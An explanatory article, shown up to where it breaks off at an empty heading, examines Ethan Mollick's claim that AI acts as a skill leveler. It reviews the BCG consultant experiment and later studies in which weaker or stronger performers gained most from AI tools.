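# Ethan Mollick on AI as a skill leveler and who gains most from AI

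## What Mollick claimed in September 2023

The management scholar Ethan Mollick uses "skill leveler" to mean a technology that helps weaker performers more than stronger ones, narrowing the gap between them. In September 2023 he argued that AI does this across much of professional work. By AI he meant large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT that produce text in reply to a written request. His evidence was an experiment he had helped run at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and several experiments by other researchers. His emphasis had shifted by the time of *The Overhang*, in which Mollick (2026) wrote about using one's deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste and agency, which strong performers presumably already have more of.

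Mollick teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and co-directs its Generative AI Labs. According to Wharton's *Ethan Mollick* page, TIME named him one of the most influential people in AI, and he has won an award for teaching MBA students. Managers and teachers mostly learn of his ideas through his newsletter, One Useful Thing, and *Co-Intelligence* (2024), his bestselling book about working with AI. Christopher Mims, who profiled him for the Wall Street Journal, described him as a go-to expert for policymakers and corporate leaders.

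### The argument

Mollick (2023) gave the fullest early version of the claim in *Everyone is above average*, a newsletter post of 24 September 2023. He started from the size of the skill gaps between people who do the same job. His examples of fields where the best and the worst are very far apart included programming, middle management and radiology. Employers who can find, train and keep the best people benefit greatly, and much of schooling and working life goes into producing them.

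People are also better at some tasks than others. The best salesperson in a firm is usually not its best sales manager. A doctor has to diagnose patients, treat them, give advice, fill out expense reports and oversee the office staff, and probably no doctor is equally good at all of it. So even excellent workers have weak spots and need an organization that lets them concentrate on what they do best.

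AI comes in at this point. In the BCG experiment, consultants who had tested in the lower half of the group improved the quality of their work by 43% with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, against 17% for the upper half, and Mollick cited similar results for writers, law students and customer service staff. He concluded that AI brings the weakest performers up to the old average or well past it, and so puts a floor under everyone's performance. He compared this with manual labor: it used to matter how fast a person could dig a ditch, and once a machine did the digging it stopped mattering. (He had been a little more careful in *Centaurs and Cyborgs* (2023), a slightly earlier post, where he made the same comparison with miners and the steam shovel but added that AI was not quite at that level.)

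Everyone is bad at something, so if AI turns poor performers into decent ones, people can now use it to make up for their own weaknesses. Mollick expected this to help entrepreneurs, including those far from the usual technology hubs, who could use AI as a cofounder with the skills they lack. He also expected it to help criminals.

This last step goes further than the evidence he had. The experiments compared different people on one kind of work. They did not test whether AI could make up for a gifted salesperson's weaknesses in a management job. The extension is still plausible, since AI may help people with their weak spots in much the same way it helps weaker performers with their ordinary work.

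Mollick explained why AI levels skills in a TIME interview, *How Management and Expertise Can Increase in Value With AI*. He said AI does a lot of tasks at about the 80th percentile. A weaker worker who passes along the AI's output therefore moves up to roughly that level, and in such cases the AI is doing most of the work. On this account, the leveling depends on how good the AI is relative to the worker. Someone already at the 90th percentile has little to gain from the AI's output and could even do worse by accepting it.

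### Leveler, escalator, kingmaker

In the second half of the post, Mollick named two possible outcomes besides leveling. If AI is an escalator, it raises everyone by about the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. If it is a kingmaker, it gives very large gains to the few people who are best at using it.

Mollick had two reasons to suspect that the leveling of 2023 might give way to an escalator, in which everyone gets more done but their ranking stays much the same. The models of the time may have been too weak to help top performers, or top performers may have needed more training and practice before AI helped them much. If either was right, he reasoned, the escalator would follow after a period of adjustment. The two explanations need different tests, because better models should remove the first obstacle without any effort from workers, while only time spent with the tools would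 remove the second.

In Mollick's kingmaker scenario, some people may have a natural or learned gift for working with language models. He linked this gift to what he called cyborg practices, in which a person and an AI pass small pieces of a task back and forth, for instance by starting a sentence and letting the AI finish it. These people would improve by "orders of magnitude" while others gained a little, and employers would compete for them as they now compete for star performers. The terms have stayed in use, and College Board's *The Education Equation Podcast* listed "leveler…or a kingmaker" among the points from a conversation with him about education.

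An example with invented numbers makes the patterns easier to tell apart. Two workers score 40 and 60 on some task without AI.

| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Gap in points | Stronger score ÷ weaker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1.50 |
| Leveler | 62 (+22, or 55%) | 66 (+6, or 10%) | 4 | 1.06 |
| Equal gain | 55 (+15, or 38%) | 75 (+15, or 25%) | 20 | 1.36 |
| Equal percentage gain | 52 (+12, or 30%) | 78 (+18, or 30%) | 26 | 1.50 |

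Here, "escalator" means the equal gain. Mollick's caption for it was that skill rises for everyone "at roughly the same rate", which would fit the equal percentage gain in the last row of the table about as well. An equal percentage gain keeps the ratio between the workers the same but widens the gap from 20 points to 26.

In every row with AI, both workers end up above the old average of 50, so the post's title would be true under any of these patterns. Everyone passing the old average is good news about the level of performance, but it doesn't show whether the weaker workers have caught up with the stronger ones.

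Two more workers illustrate the kingmaker case. Both score 50 without AI, but one uses it clumsily and reaches 55, while the other uses it very well and reaches 500. (The score has to be something without a ceiling, such as units of work finished in a month.) Their earlier scores would not have predicted this difference. A researcher who grouped people only by their scores without AI would put these two together and report an average of about 278 with AI, which is far from either worker's score.

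The post does not name the pattern in which stronger performers could gain more because they know more about the subject. The kingmaker pattern does not cover this, since a person can be excellent at using AI and know little about the field, or the reverse. In the TIME interview, Mollick raised a similar possibility, that top people could pull far ahead with AI because it takes over the tasks they dislike and frees them to do what they do best. He treated the question as open.

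### Four meanings of "gaining most"

Two people can read the same result in the table and disagree about who gained most, because the answer depends on the measure. In the equal-gain row, the weaker worker has the larger percentage gain (38% against 25%), but both workers have the same absolute gain, meaning points. In the last row, the percentage gains are equal and the stronger worker gains more points. By final rank, meaning who does best once everyone has AI, the stronger worker comes first in every row, including the leveler's.

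Mollick's headline figures for BCG were percentages, which compare people with their own earlier scores, according to Wharton's summary of the experiment. Gains of 43% and 17% would take the workers in the example from 40 and 60 to about 57 and 70. This is leveling by either measure, though 13 points of the original 20-point gap remain. How much of a gap such percentages close depends on its initial size.

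AI can improve a person's work and still lower their pay. Suppose an employer paid a stronger worker extra for being 50% better than a colleague. With AI, that worker does better work than before but is only 6% better than the colleague, so most of the reason for the extra pay is gone. In 2023, Mollick asked whether companies would hire less skilled people and boost their performance with AI, expect more from everyone, or cut wages and headcount. He left the question open, saying the answers would depend on choices that companies were about to make.

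### The limits he set

Mollick stated some limits in the same post, while disagreeing with a chief executive he had heard on a panel. The executive employed a few hundred engineers and had been experimenting with GPT-4. He predicted that within 18 months the company would need only 20% as many engineers and could hire them straight out of high school, and he expected the same for sales and marketing. Mollick thought the prediction was wrong, even though it follows fairly naturally from the idea that AI makes weak workers good.

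His first objection was that a job is a bundle of tasks, many of which still need human judgment. The second was the jagged frontier, his and his coauthors' name for the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly. *Centaurs and Cyborgs* pictures it as a fortress wall, with towers that jut out and stretches that fold back toward the center. AI can do the tasks inside the wall, but the wall is invisible, and two tasks that look equally hard can lie on opposite sides of it. In 2023, writing a sonnet was inside and writing a poem of exactly 50 words was outside, because the models handled text in chunks called tokens, not in words, and kept missing the count. In *Co-Existence*, his second book on AI, Mollick (2026) put winning a gold medal at the Math Olympiad inside the frontier and reliably counting the objects in a picture outside it.

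Both objections weaken leveling as well as replacement. Suppose half of a job lies inside the frontier and half outside, and two workers score 40 and 60 on each half without AI. With AI, they score 62 and 66 on the inside half and the same as before on the outside half. Their averages for the whole job are then 51 and 63. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but a study of the inside tasks alone would have found a gap of 4. This assumes both workers know which tasks are inside the frontier. A worker who gives the AI a task outside it may do worse than before.

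Mollick expected AI to free up time for more valuable work rather than eliminate the engineering department's jobs. None of the experiments he cited was designed to test this forecast.

### The claim in *Co-Intelligence*

Mollick repeated the claim with more confidence and little change in his 2024 book, *Co-Intelligence*. He wrote that in study after study the biggest boost goes to people with "the lowest initial ability", and that AI "turns poor performers into good performers". He cited the same fields (writing, creativity, law) and added a figure from a call center, where the lowest performers became 35 percent more productive while experienced workers gained very little. He wrote that at BCG the gap between the average performances of top and bottom performers had shrunk from 22 percent to 4 percent, and that even the highest performers had gained. He also called AI "a great leveler,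 turning everyone into an excellent worker", a line that getAbstract quoted in its review. "Excellent" is stronger than anything in the post, where he had written of a minimum level.

In the book, Mollick also asked whether all this means the death of expertise, and answered that he did not think so. Much of his answer repeats the post nearly word for word, but he replaced the ending, about AI freeing up time for better work, with one about AI allowing people to build "a narrow slice of area expertise" and act as the human who oversees the AI. In a review of *Co-Intelligence*, Lim (2024) summarized a chapter that goes further: somebody has to catch and correct the AI's mistakes, which takes expertise, and expertise comes from long practice with feedback, which AI may disrupt by taking over the tasks on which beginners learn.

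These passages are in some tension. If overseeing AI takes expertise, someone who performs poorly alone will do well with AI only while the AI is right, and an expert has an advantage that would barely show up in a test on tasks inside the frontier.

### What an experiment has to measure

To test whether AI narrows skill differences between people, researchers first need to measure each person's baseline performance, which is how well they do a task before getting AI. They then sort people into weaker and stronger performers. This sorting is always a little wrong, because some people score badly on the first test through bad luck and will do better on the next one with or without AI.

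This is one reason for a control group, a set of similar people who do the same work without AI. The gain from AI is the difference between the two groups' improvements, which can be much smaller than the improvement people show over their own baseline. If workers with AI go from 40 and 60 to 62 and 66, while similar workers in the control group go from 40 and 60 to 46 and 54 purely because luck evened out, the gains from AI are 16 and 12 points. AI still has some leveling effect, but most of the narrowing from 20 points to 4 would have happened anyway. Mollick and his colleagues assigned people to the groups at random at BCG, which makes it likely that the groups were alike to begin with.

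The result will also look like leveling if graders mark work out of 10 and the best people already get 9, because those people cannot gain more than a point, however much AI helps them. Studies also use different units, such as marks or customer calls per hour, so researchers often convert gains into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average (formally, the square root of the average squared distance). For scores of 40 and 60 it is 10 points, so a worker who gains 5 points has gained half a standard deviation. It also measures the spread of scores in the table, where it falls to 2 under the leveler, stays at 10 under the equal gain and rises to 13 under the equal percentage gain.

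Finally, the kind of AI people use matters. A chatbot answers one prompt at a time while the person does or directs each step. An agent works toward a goal through many steps by itself, using software tools. Mollick (2026) gave an example from his own work in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*. With a chatbot, making the charts for that post would have meant guiding the AI through each step in a chat window. In October 2026 he gave an agent a couple of sentences of suggestions, and it did the research, graphing and layouts in minutes, after which he picked among the versions. The consultants, writers and law students of 2023 had no such agents, so they worked one step at a time and had to decide what to ask for and what to do with each answer.

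## The experiments behind the claim and later tests of it

### What the consultants did

Mollick's main evidence came from an experiment with 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants who do not manage others. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), the final account of the experiment, appeared in Organization Science. Some of its numbers differ from those in the working paper Mollick cited in 2023.

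Everyone first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good requests to it.

As a baseline task, 385 of the consultants had 30 minutes to invent a new drink and plan its launch. They then had 90 minutes for 18 tasks about a new shoe, such as listing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. These tasks lay inside the jagged frontier, because the researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave good answers to them from simple requests. MBA students marked the answers from 1 to 10.

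The other 373 consultants had to work out which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers built this case to fall outside the frontier. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
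| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the recommendation (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The best-known figures are averages over the two AI groups. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, about 92% of the 18 rather than 82%. They also reached the last task 25.1% faster. Speed was measured this way because everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes.

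Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues reported a quality gain of more than 40% in their working paper (2023) and 32% in the published version, which has the same title. Three people graded each answer for the published version and two for the working paper, which probably explains the change. The gain also depends a lot on who grades the answers. It was 17% to 19% when GPT-4 graded them, and 36% to 39% when students of product and industrial design graded all 18 tasks. Design students who judged only the creativity of single shoe ideas put it at 12% to 14%.

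On the brand case, AI users gave the correct answer 19 percentage points less often than the control group. (The article's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but relative to the control group's 84% the drop is about 23%.) The overview seems to have lowered accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups is only borderline significant. AI users also wrote more coherent and persuasive recommendations, even when they had picked the wrong brand.

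Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare the stronger and weaker halves only on the shoe tasks, so their evidence for leveling comes entirely from work they chose because GPT-4 was good at it.

### How much the gap shrank

The gains of 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half come from the working paper, where the researchers split the AI users by baseline score. The published article has the same pattern but not these figures. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), which summarizes the published version, reports gains of 31% for the lower half and 11% for the upper half.

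Both pairs of percentages compare people's scores on 18 tasks about a shoe with their own earlier scores on a plan for a drink. The gains of 31% and 11% average about 20%, yet AI users beat the control group by 32%. Both results can be true if people without AI scored roughly 9% lower on the shoe tasks than on the drink task. The percentages for the two halves therefore do not measure the gain from AI.

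The shrinking gap in *Co-Intelligence*, from 22% to 4%, can describe the same data as gains of 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half if the gap is a share of the upper half's score. If the upper half scored 100 at baseline and the lower half scored 22% less, or 78, those gains take them to about 117 and 112. That gap is just under 5%, and rounding in the four figures is enough to make it 4%. If the 22% is instead a share of the lower half's score, the lower half starts at 100 and the upper half at 122, and the same gains take both to about 143, leaving no gap. This is a reconstruction, since the published article contains neither the 22% nor the 4%.

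### Luck, ceilings and copying

A single 30-minute task is a noisy measure of skill, so luck partly determined which half each consultant fell into. The gap between the halves would therefore have narrowed somewhat on a second task even without AI, an effect known as regression to the mean. The control group's results could show by how much, but the published article reports separate scores for the two halves only for AI users.

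One number in the article gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. Among consultants in the same group, each extra point on the baseline task went with only about 0.17 extra points on the shoe tasks, averaged across the three groups. A third of the consultants worked without AI. For them, a baseline point would have been worth about 0.5 points if baseline scores made no difference among the AI users, and less if they made some difference. On this estimate, at least half of the baseline gap would have closed without AI.

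The 43% and 17% figures make the effect look more certain than it is, because the estimate has a wide margin of error and the gap may have narrowed partly because the two tasks rewarded different strengths. AI probably did level the consultants' work to some extent, since experiments with better comparisons also find leveling.

The spread of scores also fits poorly with the claim. If AI makes people's work more equal, the AI users' scores should have been closer together than the control group's, but they were further apart. The standard deviation was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the overview. Baseline scores may have mattered less with AI, but AI users' scores still varied, perhaps because some people were better at using GPT-4.

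A ceiling on the marks is unlikely to explain the result at BCG, where the average mark with AI was below 6 out of 10. But the quality of GPT-4's answers may have loosely limited the marks of people who copied them.

Many consultants copied GPT-4's text. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how much of it people kept, and those who kept more got better marks. The overview increased copying, which may be part of why it helped on the shoe tasks. In *AI and jobs*, a review of experiments on AI and work, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) warned that weaker users' gains on simple tasks may reflect "passive pasting", where people hand in the AI's output unchanged. The leveling is still real when people copy, because the weaker worker's output is better. But the marks are then a poor measure of what the worker can do, and an employer might ask why the worker is needed.

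*Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025), a qualitative follow-up by Randazzo, Lifshitz, Mollick and colleagues on more than 200 of the consultants, described three ways of working with AI. Cyborgs went back and forth with the AI throughout and became more skilled at using it. Centaurs kept control of the work, used AI for selected parts and deepened their domain expertise. Self-automators handed over the whole task and developed neither kind of skill.

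### Writers, support agents, law students and storytellers

The other studies Mollick cited do not all share the BCG study's weaknesses. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals two writing tasks typical of their jobs, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. Access to ChatGPT raised quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83 standard deviations, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). A quality gain of that size would move an average writer up to about the 67th percentile, if scores follow a bell curve. Weaker writers gained more. Because the people without ChatGPT also did both tasks, researchers can separate leveling from luck.

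Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents on the job while a company introduced an assistant, based on a GPT model, that suggested replies. On average, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more, and the most experienced agents gained little. This is the call center study that Mollick used in *Co-Intelligence*.

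The proposed explanation is that the tool passes on the habits of the best agents. It learned from records of past support conversations, so its suggestions can include what good agents have learned, such as which question to ask first or which fix usually works. A new agent gets this advice on the first day, while top agents mostly see suggestions for things they already do. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, describe the evidence as consistent with this explanation, which is weaker than proof. The explanation also does not apply directly to BCG, where the consultants used ordinary GPT-4, not a system trained on the work of BCG's best people.

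Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz gave law students exams with and without GPT-4. GPT-4 helped with multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. Students at the bottom of the class gained a great deal, while those at the top did worse with AI. This fits Mollick's account of leveling, but regression to the mean would also raise low scores and lower high ones, so the direction of the changes alone is weak evidence.

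Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Some could get one story idea from GPT-4, some could get up to five, and some got none. The researchers had first measured each writer's creativity by asking for a list of words that were as unrelated as possible. Access to AI ideas improved the stories of the less creative writers most and made little difference to those of the most creative. Stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. At BCG, too, AI users' shoe ideas were better but more similar, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report this trade-off across several fields. The similarity may matter more to a firm that wants a wide range of ideas than to one that wants one good idea from each employee.

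### Argentina: taking the AI away

A newer experiment addresses several of these problems. Between September and November 2025, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, and gave a random half of them an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a problem in a business, such as a cafeteria, and a short report with text, a chart and a table. They had to write back with a diagnosis and a solution.

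The researchers compared people by education instead of by an earlier score. The less educated group had finished high school and at most part of a further course, and the more educated group had completed more than half of a university or technical program. Because education is not a noisy first attempt at the same task, regression to the mean is not the concern it was at BCG. Each group also had its own control group.

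AI raised the scores of the less educated group by 1.242 standard deviations and those of the more educated group by 0.834. The gap between them shrank by about three quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. A ceiling on scores may have narrowed the gap slightly, since among AI users 21% of the more educated and 13% of the less educated reached the top band of marks, but most people in both groups still had room to improve.

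Copying was common here too. Among those who used the assistant, 64% pasted its text in full, and the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. Right after the task, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. The more educated group was ahead by 0.300 standard deviations among people who had never had the assistant, and by 0.200 among those who had just lost it. The difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant. So AI nearly closed the gap while people had it, but most of the gap on the follow-up questions was present whether or not they had had the assistant during the task.

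Using AI did no harm on average, and less educated people who had access to it did slightly better on the follow-up questions than those who did not (by 0.171 standard deviations). How people used it seems to have mattered more. Heavy users got about the same marks on the task whether they spent little time on it or longer. On the follow-up questions, though, those who spent longer scored 0.732 standard deviations above people who used AI little and spent little time, while heavy users who spent little time scored 0.065 above that group. People chose how much time to spend, so those who spent longer may have differed in other ways, such as motivation.

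The experiment by Cruces and colleagues is the best evidence here that a chatbot can level performance on an unfamiliar written task. They designed the task so that nobody needed knowledge of a particular industry or company, so it does not test whether AI can make up for a lack of the domain expertise that many jobs require.

### Alibaba: gains at the bottom, losses at the top

In early 2024, Ni and colleagues ran a four-week experiment with 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. A randomly chosen 49% got an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant identified the customer's issue 8.2% faster, and customers rated them 0.042 points higher on a five-point scale. But the service didn't solve more problems, since customers came back with the same problem within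 three days just as often as before.

The researchers then split the agents into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the weakest fifth by 0.812 points and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.283. The top agents used its suggestions less than anyone else, so relying too much on AI does not seem to explain their decline. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted their routine. Agents handle several chats at once, and when the top agents used AI, they spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly later in a conversation.

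The 0.812 is surprisingly large for a tool that helps open chats and that the weakest agents used in only 39% of theirs. Some of it could be regression to the mean. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so four weeks of ratings are a noisy measure, and the lowest-rated agents would tend to rise and the highest-rated to fall even without AI. Ni and colleagues had a control group and say they compared agents with and without AI within each fifth. They list adjustments for each agent's usual level and for day-to-day changes across all agents, but don't mention one for a separate drift in each fifth. If they left that out, the estimates exaggerate both the gains at the bottom and the losses at the top.

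Apart from the decline in ratings, the top fifth's customers came back with the same problem more often, by 0.9 percentage points. The researchers had not sorted the agents on that measure, so the top agents' service probably did get a little worse. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, so the top fifth were the best-rated newcomers, not veterans.

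## Studies in which stronger performers gained more

### Business owners in Kenya

In most experiments with consultants, writers and support agents, AI helped weaker performers more. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a study of 640 small business owners in Kenya. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year. The businesses included fast-food restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. A random half of the owners got an adviser based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. It usually answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners got standard business training guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

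Over the next two months, the researchers asked all the owners about their revenue and profits and combined the answers into one performance score. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. The estimate was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from −0.06 to 0.16. But among owners whose businesses had been in the weaker half before the experiment, those with the adviser did about 8% worse than those without it, while in the stronger half, those with the adviser did about 15% better. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says more cautiously that high performers "may have benefited by over 15%".

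The losses are better established than the gains. In the working paper, the confidence interval for the weaker half runs from −0.15 to −0.03 standard deviations, which excludes zero, while the interval for the stronger half runs from −0.02 to 0.38, which includes it. The difference between the halves is statistically significant, and the researchers had registered this comparison in advance. Each half also had its own control group, so regression to the mean can't explain the difference. However, the owners reported their own figures, and two months is a short time for a business, since money spent on advertising lowers profits right away and may only pay off later.

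Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. When Otis and colleagues trained a model to guess from an owner's messages whether the business was strong or weak, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The two groups differed in which advice they followed. Without the adviser, 39% of the weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and with it the share was about 12 percentage points higher. Such changes lose money if they don't bring in enough new customers. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their particular business, such as a new way to get power during blackouts or gaming accessories to rent out in an internet café.

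This explanation is less certain than the split itself. It comes from an exploratory analysis of what people wrote, and the researchers did not randomly assign owners to follow different kinds of advice. It also replaced the explanation in a February 2024 draft, where Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks.

### Debaters in Spain

Roldán-Monés (*When GenAI increases inequality*, 2024) ran a debating competition for 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities in the spring of 2023. After a first round without AI, a random half got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for the remaining debates. The others could use anything on the internet except ChatGPT. Three judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored each recorded debate out of 50 points.

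ChatGPT raised scores by about 2% on average, which is not statistically significant. Students on merit scholarships scored 11.8% higher with it, and other students 1.5% higher (again not significant).

Only about 21 of the students had merit scholarships, so a few good debaters could have produced much of the difference. The difference is significant at the 1% level in the simplest analysis, but only at the 10% level after adjusting for factors such as age, gender and school grades. Roldán-Monés finds a similar result when splitting the students by their first-round scores, with gains only in the top half, but reports the size of that gain as 0.47 standard deviations in one part of the paper and 0.8 in another.

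Roldán-Monés suggests that abler students pulled ahead because debaters can't copy and paste an answer. This is only partly true here, since the rules let students read their speeches from a screen, so they could have read out an opening written by ChatGPT, though not a reply to an argument they had just heard. The judges' marks for separate skills suggest that students' judgment also mattered. With ChatGPT, scholarship students' marks for credible evidence rose by about 1.8 points out of 10, while the other students improved only in how clearly they presented their position.

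### Software developers

The largest of these studies covers 160,097 software developers who post code on the code-sharing website GitHub. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to detect AI-written functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) in more than 30 million contributions of Python code. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the US and that this had raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%, measured in contributions. Experienced developers became more productive, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit. Yet less experienced developers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced developers, according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study.

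The developers were not assigned to use AI at random, so to get closer to cause and effect, the researchers compared each developer's output in quarters when they used more AI with quarters when they used less. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as talent. The researchers also removed the effect of changes that affected all developers in the same quarter. In a preprint with the same title, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) also checked the years before AI coding tools existed, when anything their program flagged had to be a false alarm. These false alarms did not predict output, which suggests that the program was not just picking up the coding style of productive people.

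The main remaining problem is that a developer who starts an ambitious project may use more AI and post more code in the same quarter, even if the AI adds nothing. According to the preprint, the design "is not optimized for identifying causal effects".

Cui and colleagues found the opposite in three field experiments with 4,867 developers. According to Cruces and colleagues' summary, developers with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks on average, and the less experienced gained more. These experiments are stronger evidence about cause because Cui and colleagues chose at random who got the assistant.

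Both results could be right, since the settings differ. At a company, a junior developer often gets tasks that someone else has defined, and colleagues check the code. A newcomer to a public project may first have to work out what is worth contributing, and an AI that speeds up coding doesn't help much with that.

(People once widely cited a 2024 preprint on materials scientists, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, for the view that top researchers gain most from AI. It no longer counts as evidence, because MIT, where he had been a doctoral student, announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the research.)

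### Who has to judge the AI's output

In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) argue that whether AI narrows or widens the gap between stronger and weaker users depends on the "judgement burden", their name for the expertise a person needs to tell good AI output from bad. If the output is reliable, or the tool carries expert knowledge that the user lacks, weaker users can accept what they get and catch up. If the output is of mixed quality and users have to choose, people who already know the subject will choose better.

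Most of the results fit. GPT-4 was good at the shoe tasks at BCG, the customer support tool was trained on past conversations, and the task in Argentina needed no specialist knowledge. In Kenya, the average owner received about two dozen suggestions and had to know which ones suited the business. David Holtz, one of the researchers on that study, told Columbia Business School that people "need expertise as a complement to AI access". He added that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people who lack it.

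Dang and Nguyen's own data do not settle the matter. In a first-year economics course at a British university, students got AI-generated podcasts, FAQs and study guides, all checked by a tutor, for one half of the course. The researchers compared students' results between the two halves and with those of the previous year's students. The materials were associated with a gain of 2.3 marks out of 50, and about three-quarters of it came from the weakest fifth of students. The theory predicts this, but no students got unchecked materials for comparison, and weaker students might have gained just as much from any extra study guide. A direct test would give weak and strong users the same AI advice, with and without an expert to pick out the good parts.

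If the theory is right, a study's results depend heavily on the tasks it uses. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues sorted experiments by task complexity, based on how much knowledge and context the task required, how clear its goal was and how much it depended on other tasks. Beginners tended to gain more on simple tasks, while results on complex tasks were mixed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so a count of studies will make leveling look more general than it is.

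### When people are good at different things

AI improves faster at some tasks in a job than at others. Cruces and colleagues describe a model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which AI's effect on inequality depends on how capable the AI is and on whether the same people are good at all the tasks. In this model, inequality can fall and then rise again as AI improves.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two workers, A and B, write reports, which takes drafting and judgment. Each worker's total score is the sum of their drafting and judgment scores. The AI can only draft, and the workers use its draft whenever it is better than their own.

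| | A drafts better (60 vs. 20), B judges better (60 vs. 40) | A drafts better (60 vs. 20) and judges better (60 vs. 40) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A 100, B 80: gap 20 | A 120, B 60: gap 60 |
| AI drafts at 40 | A 100, B 100: gap 0 | A 120, B 80: gap 40 |
| AI drafts at 60 | A 100, B 120: gap 20 | A 120, B 100: gap 20 |

When the workers have different strengths, the AI first helps B catch up, because B was weak at drafting. Once the AI drafts as well as A, A has no advantage left, and B's better judgment puts B ahead by as much as A used to lead. Mollick's star salesperson who would make a poor sales manager has uneven strengths like these.

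When A is better at both tasks, the gap in the table only shrinks, but it can grow again if the AI also saves time. Suppose both workers used to spend half the day drafting. If the AI takes over the drafting at a level of 60 and they spend the whole day on judgment, their judgment scores double, to 120 for A and 80 for B. The totals are then 180 and 140, and the gap rises from 20 back to 40. Mollick suggested something similar in TIME, that AI could free top people to do what they do best.

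The leveling seen in 2023 could therefore be real but temporary. An experiment on one kind of task with one generation of AI cannot rule this out.

### Skill with AI as a separate trait

In Mollick's kingmaker scenario, being good with AI is a talent of its own. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found some support for this among 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some, chosen at random, could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others 48%.

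How much students gained from ChatGPT depended on their competence in using AI (p < 0.05), by which Anand and Idan mean writing clear requests, checking the answers and refining them. Students with high grades did not gain noticeably more than students with low grades (p = 0.59, meaning that if grades made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance 59% of the time). Prior knowledge of the subject did not clearly matter either (p = 0.2). Beginners gained more than advanced students, but only if they were good at using AI.

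These results are tentative. A study of 179 students can easily miss a real effect of grades. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the students who remained in the two groups may not have been comparable. The paper also describes the measure of competence inconsistently, as a self-assessment in one place and as something inferred from students' behavior in another.

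Even taken at face value, the study supports only half of the kingmaker pattern. It suggests that skill with AI is distinct from good grades, but it does not show a few people gaining enormously. Guidance may also replace some of that skill. There is borderline evidence that beginners given a list of topics in a sensible order did somewhat better than those left to find their own way with ChatGPT, and the list seemed to help most when students were weak at using AI, though that evidence is borderline too.

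Competence with AI may also overlap with domain expertise, because people who know a subject can check answers about it more easily. In Kenya, strong and weak business owners asked similar questions, so their results could have diverged because some were better at judging the answers, and probably not because some were better at writing requests.

### From better work to pay and jobs

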